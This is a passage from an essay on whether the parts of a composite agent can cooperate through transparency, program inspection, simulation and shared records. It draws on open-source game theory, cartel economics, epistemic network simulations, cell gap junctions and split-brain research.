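
The limit has to be high because even obvious facts take space to prove. If CUPOD can consider only proofs of up to 10 characters, it can't prove that a program whose only instruction is to defect will defect, so it cooperates and gets −1. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof.

These programs can cooperate without having identical code, which CliqueBot requires. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and Oesterheld shows that FairBot also cooperates with the program that runs its opponent. Parts from different makers could therefore cooperate without agreeing on a common design.

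FairBot misses some easy gains because it cooperates even with a program that would cooperate whatever FairBot did. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator, earning 3. No program is best against every opponent, though, because someone could always write an opponent that defects against that program alone.

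These results support premise 3, that parts without ignorance can make and keep efficient agreements, in a case where nobody has any goodwill and no court exists. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent agents will therefore cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because the results assume perfectly reliable exchange of source code and the programs may need impractically long computations. The reliability assumption leaves a small role for an enforcer, since something has to guarantee that the program a part shows is the one that runs. This guarantee may be easier to get for parts of a single system than for separate companies.

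Another obstacle is that a neural network has no source code that explains its choices. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the network's behaviour depends on numerical parameters that another agent cannot interpret. The paper represents each agent's strategy as readable code, and uses a language model to read the opponent's code and rewrite the agent's own in response. This worked in several coordination games and in a simple foraging task. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models asked to write programs for games in which players can read each other's code produced programs that analysed the opponent's program and adapted to it. However, a language model can misread code, so relying on one gives up FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

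### Cooperation from a similarity score

Parts can cooperate with much less access than this. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues gave each program only one number, which measures how different the two programs are.

In their main example, each player chooses a threshold for their program. Each program receives a reported difference, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. The program cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than its own threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the reported difference is at most 1, so both always cooperate.

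Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so this player cooperates only when its noise is at most 0.8, and defects 20% of the time. The other player cooperates when its noise is at most 0.9, and defects 10% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from the other player's. So neither player has a reason to lower its threshold.

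The same game also has worse equilibria. Two players with thresholds of 0.5 cooperate only half the time, and two with thresholds of 0 never cooperate. In both cases, neither player can gain by changing alone. The researchers prove that for a suitable measure of difference, a single number, or even a yes-or-no signal, can sustain all the cooperative outcomes that full access to source code can. They also show that in a class of symmetric games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, measures that meet a few intuitive conditions leave only one efficient equilibrium, which treats both players equally.

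That equilibrium can be hard to learn. When the researchers randomly initialized neural networks and let them take turns improving against each other, the networks generally learned to defect. They reached partial cooperation only after the researchers trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against randomly generated opponents.

### Paying to simulate another agent

Inspecting another agent usually takes time or money. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to find out exactly what the other will do.

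In the leading example, a saver considers handing $100,000 to an AI assistant made by a company called Bobble. An honest assistant would make a $50,000 profit for the saver and Bobble to split, but a dishonest one would let Bobble take the whole $150,000. The saver expects to be cheated and declines, so neither gains anything.

Now suppose the saver can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant first. In the new equilibrium, Bobble makes the assistant honest 93% of the time. The saver runs the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. Neither side can do better:

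- Bobble earns $25,000 from honesty. Cheating earns $150,000 one time in six, which also averages $25,000.
- The saver earns 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250 by simulating. Blind trust earns 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000, which is also $16,250.

If the price of a simulation fell to $1,000, the saver would still run it five times in six, because at that rate Bobble gains nothing by cheating more or less often. But Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time. A cheaper simulation therefore makes Bobble cheat less without making the saver run it more often. There is still another equilibrium, in which Bobble usually cheats and the saver walks away without running the simulation.

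Kovařík and colleagues prove that if distrust of the player who can be simulated is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had before. In other games, simulation can do harm. Suppose two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100. The second would keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first could try to guess the password and steal the money, but a wrong guess would mean prison, so without simulation the money is safe and the business goes ahead. If the first could simulate the second choosing a password with few resources, the first could easily steal the money. The second would expect this and refuse to start the business, so neither would earn the 100.

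Simulation can also hurt only the player who uses it. In one small game that Kovařík and colleagues describe, free simulation can cut the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1, because the other player can pick a stubborn move, knowing that the simulator will see it and give way. These examples show that whether removing ignorance leads towards cooperation, as Premise 2 assumes, depends on who learns what and what they can do with it. The simulated player must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game, or it could behave well only in simulations.

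### Disclosing private information on conditions

The password example suggests that parts should reveal a secret only to those who can't misuse it. DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can do this because, before disclosing anything, each can see how the other is committed to using the information.

The buyer and seller with values of 0.45 and 0.3 missed a worthwhile trade by haggling. Programs that can read each other could avoid this as follows.

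1. Each program holds its owner's true value in a form that the other program can check.
2. Each will open this value only to a program that will open its own, and that will then trade at the midpoint of the two values whenever both sides gain.
3. The programs read each other's rules and confirm that both meet this condition.
4. They open the values and trade at 0.375.

In ordinary haggling, a seller who learned the buyer's value would ask for a price just below 0.45. The seller's program can't do that here, because the buyer's program has already checked how the seller's will use the information. This doesn't conflict with the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which covers traders whose values nobody can check.

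Some traders would still prefer to keep their values secret. If values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a buyer with a value of 1 expects to gain 0.25 from the midpoint rule but about 0.28 from haggling. To make disclosure worthwhile for everyone, the programs must also refuse to trade with any program that won't disclose. This threat would be hard to believe from a person, who would be tempted to go back to haggling, but a program's opponent can read its code and see that it will carry out the threat.

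Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, object that revealing agents' source code may be impractical. In their alternative, each agent proposes an action, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds them only if everyone commits. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the agents never see one another's strategies. However, the environment enforces the plan, so the method still needs the outside enforcer that transparency was supposed to replace.

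### How much transparency cooperation needs

A program may have full access to another's source code, no access, or many kinds of partial access. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these cases with a transparency map. For each program a player might submit, the map specifies what the opponent's program will believe about it, as a probability for every program it could be. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the submitted program, while under no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the player submits.

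Their main theorem gives a condition under which access is useless. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that takes whatever action the player likes and looks the same to the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which players don't randomise between programs have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the ordinary game.

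The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose two programs cooperate, and one player swaps in a lookalike that defects. The other program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and the player who made the swap gets 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

The kind of information shared therefore matters more than the amount. If the other parts see only how a program behaves in a fixed set of tests, it can behave differently everywhere else. If a subagent publishes everything it has read and most of its code but hides the line that chooses its action, the others have no more reason to trust it. A one-bit similarity signal can support cooperation better, provided it changes when the program's behavior changes.

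Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1 used above and a library of eight programs:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperate |
| DefectBot | Always defect |
| TitForTatBot | Do what the opponent would do to CooperateBot |
| DBot | Do the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperate only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
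| EBot | Defect if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DUPOC | Defect unless there is a proof that the opponent cooperates |
| CUPOD | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent defects |

Even when these programs can read each other completely, they don't always cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, solving a problem that Critch and colleagues had left open. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a pair must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

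With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Players may choose among programs at random, so the table gives an example mixture for each player.

| Group | Example | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DUPOC | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot | 0 | 0 |

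Some fully cooperative equilibria also include CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, but in every such equilibrium both players use DUPOC at least one time in nine. Cooperation would break down without DUPOC. DefectBot exploits CooperateBot, so the mixture needs programs that punish DefectBot. TitForTatBot does this, but OBot exploits TitForTatBot, and DUPOC is the only one of the three programs in the mixture that defects against OBot.

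The researchers simulated populations in which programs spread when they earned more than average, to see which equilibrium would emerge. They started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs designed to defect against DUPOC or CUPOD specifically, 97.5% of the populations still did.

The researchers then gave each program only partial information about its opponent. Each program's belief was spread over the programs most similar to its real opponent, judged by either their behaviour or their code. The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. For example, identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a level of 1/3 is equivalent to having one of those answers.

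A program that can't be certain which opponent it faces also needs a rule for when to cooperate. Each program cooperates if it assigns a high enough total probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. The researchers call the minimum probability required the program's caution. The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

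| Caution | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency above the threshold. Every simulated population reached it there, and none did below the threshold. For instance, with behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, all populations ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level, including those above the threshold.

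The exceptions were three narrow ranges of low transparency, all with behavioural information. The widest was from 0.34 to 0.37, at a caution of 0.9. In these ranges the populations cycled among four programs without settling, and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time. Above each range, cooperation disappeared again until transparency reached the threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues derive their thresholds from eight chosen programs in a single game, and they do not prove a general law that more transparency means more cooperation. Extra information helps programs detect a defector, but it also changes the beliefs they act on, so an outcome that is stable at one level of transparency might not be stable at a higher one.

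### What it costs to verify another program

The results also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Suppose DUPOC meets DBot. DUPOC would defect against DefectBot, because it would search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and find none. DBot does the opposite, so it cooperates with DUPOC. But to prove this, DUPOC has to prove that its own search against DefectBot would fail, and that proof must fit within the same length limit as the search.

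A proof that a bounded search fails may be longer than the search's own limit. One example is a program that searches for a proof, up to some length, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The search must fail, because if the program found a proof, it would cooperate and contradict what was proved. So the program defects. If a proof of that failure always fit within the same limit, it would yield a proof that the program defects, which the program would find and then cooperate, a contradiction. Nobody knows in general how much longer than the limit such a proof must be.

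The results above come from Duclaux and colleagues' assumption that these certificates don't fit, so DUPOC defects against both DBot and EBot. They also tried the opposite assumption, under which DUPOC cooperates with both. With full transparency, 95.9% of populations then reached full cooperation. With partial transparency, full cooperation still emerged at high levels of transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold. For the more cautious programs, it was possible at some low levels, impossible at higher ones, and possible again at still higher ones. The finding that cooperation rises steadily is therefore less secure than the finding that it is possible when transparency is high.

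This also weakens the link between access and knowledge in premise 2. A part may read every line of another part's program and still not know what the other part will do, because working it out would take too long.

### From one game to every choice

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a favourable case because it has one obvious outcome for both programs to aim for. Most decisions have several efficient outcomes. Ann and Bill, for example, could accept both pizza swaps, which is better for Ann, or roll the die, which is better for Bill. If each one's program will sign only the contract its owner prefers, the programs will sign nothing, even though each can read the other perfectly. This is worse for both Ann and Bill than either contract.

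Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games turn those games into coordination or bargaining problems, and offer no way to solve them. Oesterheld and colleagues note that full access to source code also creates many new equilibria, some of them worse for every player than the equilibria of the original game.

Parts that reach an efficient outcome in each game can still be incoherent overall, like the committee that traded Ann's utility against Bill's at one rate on Monday and another on Tuesday. To avoid this, the parts need a single agreement that fixes the rate for all their decisions.

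Transparent programs could keep an agreement like that if each could prove that the others would follow it in every situation they might face. Those proofs get harder as the programs and games become more complex. The parts would also have to agree on the rate of exchange first, and they can't learn what it should be by reading one another's code.

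## Watching one another's conduct, and cases where more information does harm

Proving what another program will do can take too long, and other parts can learn little from reading a neural network. It is simpler for parts that meet repeatedly to look at what the others did before and treat them accordingly.

Suppose two parts play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. As before, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. The parts value payoffs less the later they come, and a discount factor measures by how much. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 one round later and 0.81 two rounds later.

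The parts can't see each other's moves, and their own payoffs arrive too late to reveal cheating. But they share a log that records each act of cheating with probability q and never records cheating that didn't happen. Both parts cooperate until cheating appears in the log, and then both defect forever. Whether this works depends on the discount factor, d.

1. Cheating once gains 3 − 2 = 1.
2. Cooperation in all later rounds is worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d).
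3. A part that cheats loses all of this with probability q, so its expected loss is q × 2d/(1 − d).
4. Cheating doesn't pay if this loss is at least 1, which means that d must be at least 1/(1 + 2q).

To sustain cooperation, the parts need a discount factor of at least 0.33 if the log records every defection, 0.5 if it records half of them, and 0.83 if it records one in ten. The threat to defect forever is believable because neither part can gain by cooperating alone once the other has stopped. But defecting from the start is also an equilibrium, so even a perfect log doesn't guarantee cooperation.

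False alarms make cooperation wasteful. With a perfect record and a discount factor of 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to each part. If the log wrongly records cheating in 10% of rounds, cooperation lasts ten rounds on average and its value falls to about 10.5. The parts lose almost half the possible value even though none of them cheats, whereas under Premise 3, parts without ignorance can make and keep agreements that waste nothing.

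A record of conduct can also give parts a reason to share what they know. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments*, study companies that could warn one another about cyberattacks but would damage their own reputations by doing so. Suppose each of ten companies gains 1 from every other company's disclosures and loses 5 by making its own. If they all disclose, each gains 9 − 5 = 4, yet each would do better by keeping quiet, whatever the others do. Naghizadeh and Liu show that companies that are patient enough can sustain disclosure with a rating system that judges their honesty imperfectly. Without such a system, they can sustain it by telling one another their private assessments.

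### Why a better record usually helps

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that improving the signals players receive about one another's conduct expands the set of payoffs they can sustain. Here, one signal is better than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second.

The parts can still sustain everything they could before, because they can agree to ignore the improvement. Suppose a log that catches all cheats replaces one that catches half of them. Whenever cheating appears in the new log, the parts could toss a coin in public and disregard the entry if the coin lands tails. They would then act on half of all cheats on average, as they did with the old log.

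Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, set out conditions for a version of this result that also covers changing circumstances. All players must see the same signals and base their actions only on those signals. They must also know everything else that affects their payoffs and share a source of randomness. Under these conditions, better public signals never shrink the set of sustainable outcomes. The argument fails if players receive private signals, because nobody can make a player ignore what only that player has seen.

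### News that arrives too early

Partners with an unreliable record of each other's conduct can sometimes gain by checking it less often. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when monitoring is imperfect and the interest rate is low, faster reporting reduces the possibilities for cooperation.

In a simple example of this, two patient partners see only whether each day's joint result is good or bad. The result is bad on 20% of days if both work, and on 60% if one shirks. Shirking for a day saves a partner 1 unit of effort. A bad result doesn't show who shirked, so any punishment hurts both.

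- Suppose the partners see the result every day and punish each bad one. Shirking raises the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points, so the punishment must take 2.5 units from each partner to deter it. Partners who both work still suffer this on 20% of days, and lose an average of 0.5 a day.
- Suppose they see the results every two days and punish only if both are bad. If both work, this happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Shirking on one day raises the chance to 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, so the punishment must take 12.5 units. Partners who both work lose an average of 0.04 × 12.5 = 0.5 every two days, or 0.25 a day.

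The delay therefore halves the waste. It works only because neither partner knows the first day's result on the second day. Otherwise, a partner who saw that the first day had gone well could shirk on the second without risk. The partners must also value their future together enough for a loss of 12.5 to be possible, so the interest rate has to be low. This is consistent with Kandori, who compares signals that differ in quality, not in timing.

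Learning an outcome too early can also prevent parts from insuring each other. Suppose one of two parts will receive 100 units of a resource, with even odds, and each part's utility is the square root of what it gets. Before they know who will win, both want to agree to share equally, because each would then get 50 units and a utility of about 7.07. If someone reveals the winner before they agree, the winner has no reason to share. Before the reveal, each part therefore has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, for an average of 5.

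Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found this effect in markets. People who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal what will happen until they have traded. In the example, receiving 25 units for certain also gives a utility of 5, so each part would give up to 25 of its 50 units to prevent the announcement.

Hirshleifer notes that the harm doesn't arise if people trade before the news comes out, and that useful news may be worth having anyway. The two parts would break even if early warning let the winner turn the 100 units into 200, since half of √200 is 7.07. *The Two Faces of Information* weighs these effects in a model of a whole economy and finds conditions under which public information, even when free and precise, leaves society worse off because people lose more from having less insurance than they gain from being able to prepare.

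This affects many of the bargains that could unify a composite agent. Alice and Bob's coin toss for the cake works only if they agree to it before the coin lands, and their bet on the horses only if they make it before the race. Parts that pool every observation as soon as it arrives have less time to make such deals.

Hirshleifer also shows that one trader can profit by learning something before everyone else, even when the knowledge is worth nothing to the traders as a group. The parts of a composite agent may therefore waste effort trying to learn things before one another.

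### Knowledge that makes cheating pay

Sugaya and Wolitzky retell a story about two sellers who must each fill a cart with ice cream or umbrellas. Suppose the right product for the weather earns 10 if only one seller has it and 3 each if both do, while the wrong product earns nothing. Without a forecast, one seller can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects to earn 5. If they hear a forecast before they pack, both bring the right product, and each earns 3.

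Sugaya and Wolitzky use the story to introduce a puzzle about cartels, which are groups of firms that try to act as a single seller at their customers' expense. Some cartels hid each member's sales from the others, though one might expect members to watch each other as closely as possible. Members of a European graphite cartel passed around a calculator and secretly added their own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Members of several other cartels reported their sales to an intermediary that gave back only totals.

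More information can affect a cartel in three ways:

- It makes cheating easier to detect.
- It helps members adjust the agreed prices to market conditions.
- It helps a member choose the most profitable way to cheat.

Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the last effect can outweigh the others when each firm agrees to sell only in its home market. They assume that firms always notice when a rival enters their market, and can set the best price at home without knowing conditions elsewhere. Details of rivals' sales then don't help firms detect entry or set prices, but they help a firm see which markets are worth invading.

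We can calculate the size of the temptation in a simplified version of one of their examples. Customers in a rival's market buy either 3 − p or 4 − p units at price p, with equal probability. The rival has no production costs and charges the most profitable price, which is 1.5 when demand is low and 2 when it is high. An invader has a cost of 1 per unit and must undercut the rival.

If the invader doesn't know the level of demand, it can charge just under 1.5 and always win the market. It then sells 2 units on average at a profit of 0.5 each, for an average profit of 1. Charging just under 2 wins the market only when demand is high, and also earns 1 on average. If the invader knows the level of demand, it can pick the right price each time and earn 1.375 on average. The firms therefore have to be more patient to resist invading.

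When firms can't always detect an invasion, a moderate amount of information may deter invasions best. With very little information, an invader risks detection only if it takes the rival's customers. With full information, it can choose to invade only when it is sure to win. With a moderate amount, it may get caught without having sold anything, which makes invading less attractive.

Information about conduct can do harm even if the market never changes. In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a firm will charge a low price, which keeps its rival out, only if it can charge a high price in the next round. If the rival sees the low price, it knows a high one is coming and enters the market. The firms can avoid this if a mediator tells the firm when to charge each price and hides the schedule from the rival. The proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, so it shows that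 the problem can occur but not that it is common.

*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) describes a real bidding cartel. When the cartel was worried about defection, it hid the planned winning bid from the members who were supposed to lose. A member who wanted to cheat then had to guess how low to bid, and might still lose the auction.

These cases don't show that secrecy generally helps cartels. Sugaya and Wolitzky found only weak statistical evidence that cartels that divide markets also share less detailed information, and they have shown elsewhere that full transparency is best in some standard models of competition. But a group may do best by giving all its information to an intermediary that releases only some of it. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) find that a pricing algorithm should disclose market conditions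 selectively to maximise competing firms' joint profit.

### Groups that settle too early

Sharing can also lead a group to a wrong answer even when its members have no reason to cheat each other. In a 2007 paper, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated communities of scientists. In some conditions, the communities were more reliable when their members knew less about one another's results, though they took longer to agree.

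Suppose doctors know that an old treatment works 50% of the time, but don't know that a new one works 51% of the time. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better and tells some of the others the results. A trial of the new treatment on 100 patients has about a 38% chance of fewer than 50 successes. If everyone hears about a few unlucky trials, they may all go back to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. If news travels slowly, some doctors will still be testing the new treatment when better results come in.

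The effect depends heavily on how hard the problem is. If the new treatment worked 60% of the time, a trial on 100 patients would have less than a 2% chance of producing fewer than 50 successes, and slow communication would have little benefit. *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) found that Zollman's result doesn't hold across a wider range of assumptions, and called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". Zollman's own review, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), accepts that limiting information helps only with difficult problems, and concludes that there is no simple answer to whether more connections are better.

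Zollman's result is compatible with Pynadath and Tambe's theorem that full reporting, when it carries no penalty, is always at least as good as any other communication policy for a team with one goal. The theorem assumes that the team makes the best use of the reports, whereas Zollman's scientists each test whatever looks best to them. A team with a joint plan could hear every result and still tell some members to keep testing the less promising treatment.

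Sharing conclusions without the evidence behind them creates a different problem. Zollman describes people who each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it contains more red or more blue. If the first person says red, a second person who draws two blue marbles and one red knows that the first drew at least two reds. At least half of the six marbles drawn so far are therefore red, so the second person also says red. After a few such announcements, everyone says red whatever they draw, and the group may be wrong even if most of the marbles it has drawn are blue. Showing one another the marbles would prevent this.

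Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes a 2012 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which groups of sixteen searched a map for the spot with the highest payoff. Each person saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. Groups did better when information had fewer steps to travel between members, even on difficult maps. Mason and Watts thought this was because people copied each other only partly and imprecisely, so they kept exploring. Zollman's review nevertheless lists the study among those in which limiting information sometimes helped.

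He and colleagues repeated the task with groups of sixteen language-model agents. Shorter paths had no significant benefit until the researchers told the agents to pick their first location at random. Without that instruction, the agents tended to start near the centre. This one-sentence instruction raised payoffs by more than three times the estimated difference between the networks. For copies of one model, which tend to make the same first choice, starting in different places may therefore matter more than which agents are connected.

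Other recent work on AI agents also doesn't show that fewer connections are generally better. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), groups of agents improved most when they were fully connected or arranged in a hierarchy, and more gradually in sparse networks. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) finds that too few links can leave a group inaccurate, while too many can let an early error spread. But the risk of spreading errors depends on each extra link carrying extra messages, so it doesn't grow in the same way if each agent can send only a fixed number of messages.

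Who communicates with whom may matter more than how much they communicate. In the simulations of *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), greater capacity to communicate had almost no effect by itself on how much agents learned, but tended to make things worse when agents talked mainly to others like themselves. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) shows mathematically that either a sparse or a fully connected network can be best, depending on the information people start with. One advantage of dense networks is that people who saw a long run of matching choices can infer that someone who breaks it had strong evidence.

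Later work therefore confirms that a well-connected group can settle too early, but it does not show that this usually happens when people or AI agents are connected.

### What the argument needs parts to share

When the parts have different aims, the argument from shared information depends mainly on a reliable record of past conduct that they can all see. The parts must also pool observations that affect what they should do, preferably after agreeing how to act on whatever they learn. The argument can fail if they learn who will win before they agree, or if a part learns details that show when it would gain by cheating.

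Better commitments could prevent many of these harms. If the winner of the 100 units had promised to share and couldn't back out, the announcement would do no damage. Firms that couldn't invade one another's markets could safely publish all their sales, and doctors who had agreed to keep testing both treatments could safely read every result. Parts that can't make such commitments may cooperate better if they keep some things hidden, like the two business partners in the password example.

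Therefore, even if more capable systems share more among their parts (premise 5), they are not necessarily more coherent. A capable system might do better by collecting all its information in one place and controlling which parts see it and when. Its parts would then remain partly hidden from one another, even though sharing everything would be easy.

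## Shared memory in cells, brains and teams of AI agents

In the models so far, each part knows which of its information came from the others. That distinction is less clear in some real systems, because their parts share internal state directly instead of exchanging reports. Body cells do this through tiny channels in their membranes, and the two halves of a brain do it through a thick bundle of nerve fibres. Engineers have begun to build teams of AI agents that do something similar.

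### Cells that cannot tell whose signal it is

Most signals between cells arrive from outside, as when one cell releases a hormone that attaches to receptors on another cell's surface. Gap junctions, by contrast, are channels that connect the inside of one cell to the inside of its neighbour, so small molecules can pass straight through.

The biologist Michael Levin thinks gap junctions, the channels between neighboring cells, help turn a group of cells into a single agent. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin describes an injury that makes calcium surge inside one cell. The calcium spreads through gap junctions to the next cell, which responds as if it had been injured itself, because nothing about calcium shows where it came from. This memory of injury is false for the second cell but true for the group. Levin later called the effect "owner wiping" in *Bioelectric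 networks*.

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* concludes that properly coupled cells can't hide information from each other, and that this strongly favours cooperation. Suppose two cells each act to reduce the stress they detect, and one can take an action that lowers its own stress by 3 units but raises its neighbour's by 5. If the cell were isolated, it would take the action. If gap junctions mix the two cells' stress signals evenly, both cells detect the average, which would rise by (5 − 3)/2 = 1 unit, so the cell doesn't take the action.

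The two cells now act to reduce the same quantity, which amounts to maximising an equally weighted sum of their utilities. They don't have to bargain or learn each other's utilities, because the coupling changes what each cell responds to. If Levin is right, sharing can therefore create a common goal, which team theory has to assume.

*The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) gives several examples of cells pursuing goals that no single cell could have. When experimenters move a tadpole's eyes and jaws to the wrong places, the organs travel along unusual paths and stop once they form a largely normal frog face. When experimenters disrupt the signals that distinguish an embryo's left side from its right, each side becomes "left" or "right" at random, but all the cells on that side take on the same identity. If each cell's identity were set separately, the result would be a speckled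 mixture.

Levin argues that the cells in a body are just as selfish as bacteria, but serve a larger self. The boundary of that self depends on how far information passes between the cells. A cell keeps a separate self only to the extent that it restricts the information coming in from its neighbours.

Even coupled cells share only some of their contents. According to an abstract from a 1978 joint symposium of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund and the British Association for Cancer Research, small ions and molecules pass freely between them, but large molecules stay in the cell that made them. Each cell therefore keeps its own genes and proteins. Gap junctions also open and close in response to voltage, so a cell can lose its connection to the others.

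### Cancer as a loss of coupling

Levin's account suggests that a cell cut off from the network should go back to looking after itself, which Levin thinks is what happens in cancer. The cell multiplies and moves to wherever it finds the most nutrients, treating the rest of the body as its environment. Its goals also cover a shorter period. Healthy cells maintain a body for decades, while a tumour may kill its host, and itself, within a year.

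In 1966, Werner Loewenstein and Yoshinobu Kanno found electrical coupling between normal liver cells but not between liver cancer cells, according to *Gap Junction–Mediated Communication in Melanoma*. This was only a correlation. *Cancer Prevention and Therapy of Two Types of Gap Junctional Intercellular Communication–Deficient “Cancer Stem Cell”* notes that the two researchers could not say whether the lost communication was a step toward cancer, or whether its cause was genetic.

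Levin reports that in later experiments, directly changing the voltage of a particular group of cells in genetically normal tadpoles made the tadpoles' pigment cells spread like a melanoma. Researchers also stopped human genes that normally cause tumours from doing so by making the cells' internal voltage more negative. Biologists have also known for decades that embryonic or regenerating tissue can return cancer cells to normal growth.

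The tadpole experiments show that cells can start to behave like cancer without a mutation. But voltage also affects which genes are active, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of sharing information. Levin also observed that in any one tadpole, either all the pigment cells convert or none do. The cells are still acting together as they turn cancerous, so cells can act together without acting for the body.

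Evolutionary biologists have a different explanation of why cells cooperate. All the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg and have nearly identical genes. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the body's eggs or sperm carry copies of the skin cell's genes. Genes that make skin cells serve the body therefore spread. Bodies also have safeguards: many cells with damaged DNA destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of those that don't. On this view, cancer begins when mutations produce a line of cells that outgrows its neighbours and escapes these safeguards. Losing gap junctions may be one way to escape them, or just a side effect.

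Levin regards the two accounts as complementary, and they answer partly different questions. Shared genes explain why evolution would favour cooperative cells, and gap junctions may explain how the cells cooperate. The accounts differ on what should happen when a cell has cancer-causing genes but still receives its neighbours' signals. The experiments with human tumour genes suggest that signals can sometimes override the genes, which favours Levin's account.

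### Brains with the connection cut

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two hemispheres of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere.

After a complete cut, the hemispheres behave much like the silent two-bit team. If researchers flash "hot" to a patient's right hemisphere and "dog" to the left, the patient reports seeing "dog", while the left hand may draw a fire. The patient never reports a hot dog, because each hemisphere has only one of the two words.

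Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, asked how many minds such a patient has. In one experiment, the two hemispheres see the names of different objects, and the hands then search a pile behind a screen. Each hand looks for its own object and throws away the one the other is looking for. *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, a guide to Nagel's argument, explains why every answer runs into trouble:

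- If the patient has two minds, it is odd that the hemispheres work together so well in everyday life.
- If there is only one, it can apparently attend to two separate tasks at once without connecting them.
- If a second mind appears only during experiments, something in the brain ought to change when they begin, and nothing does.

Nagel concluded that the question has no answer. In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, Schechter holds that some human beings have more than one mind.

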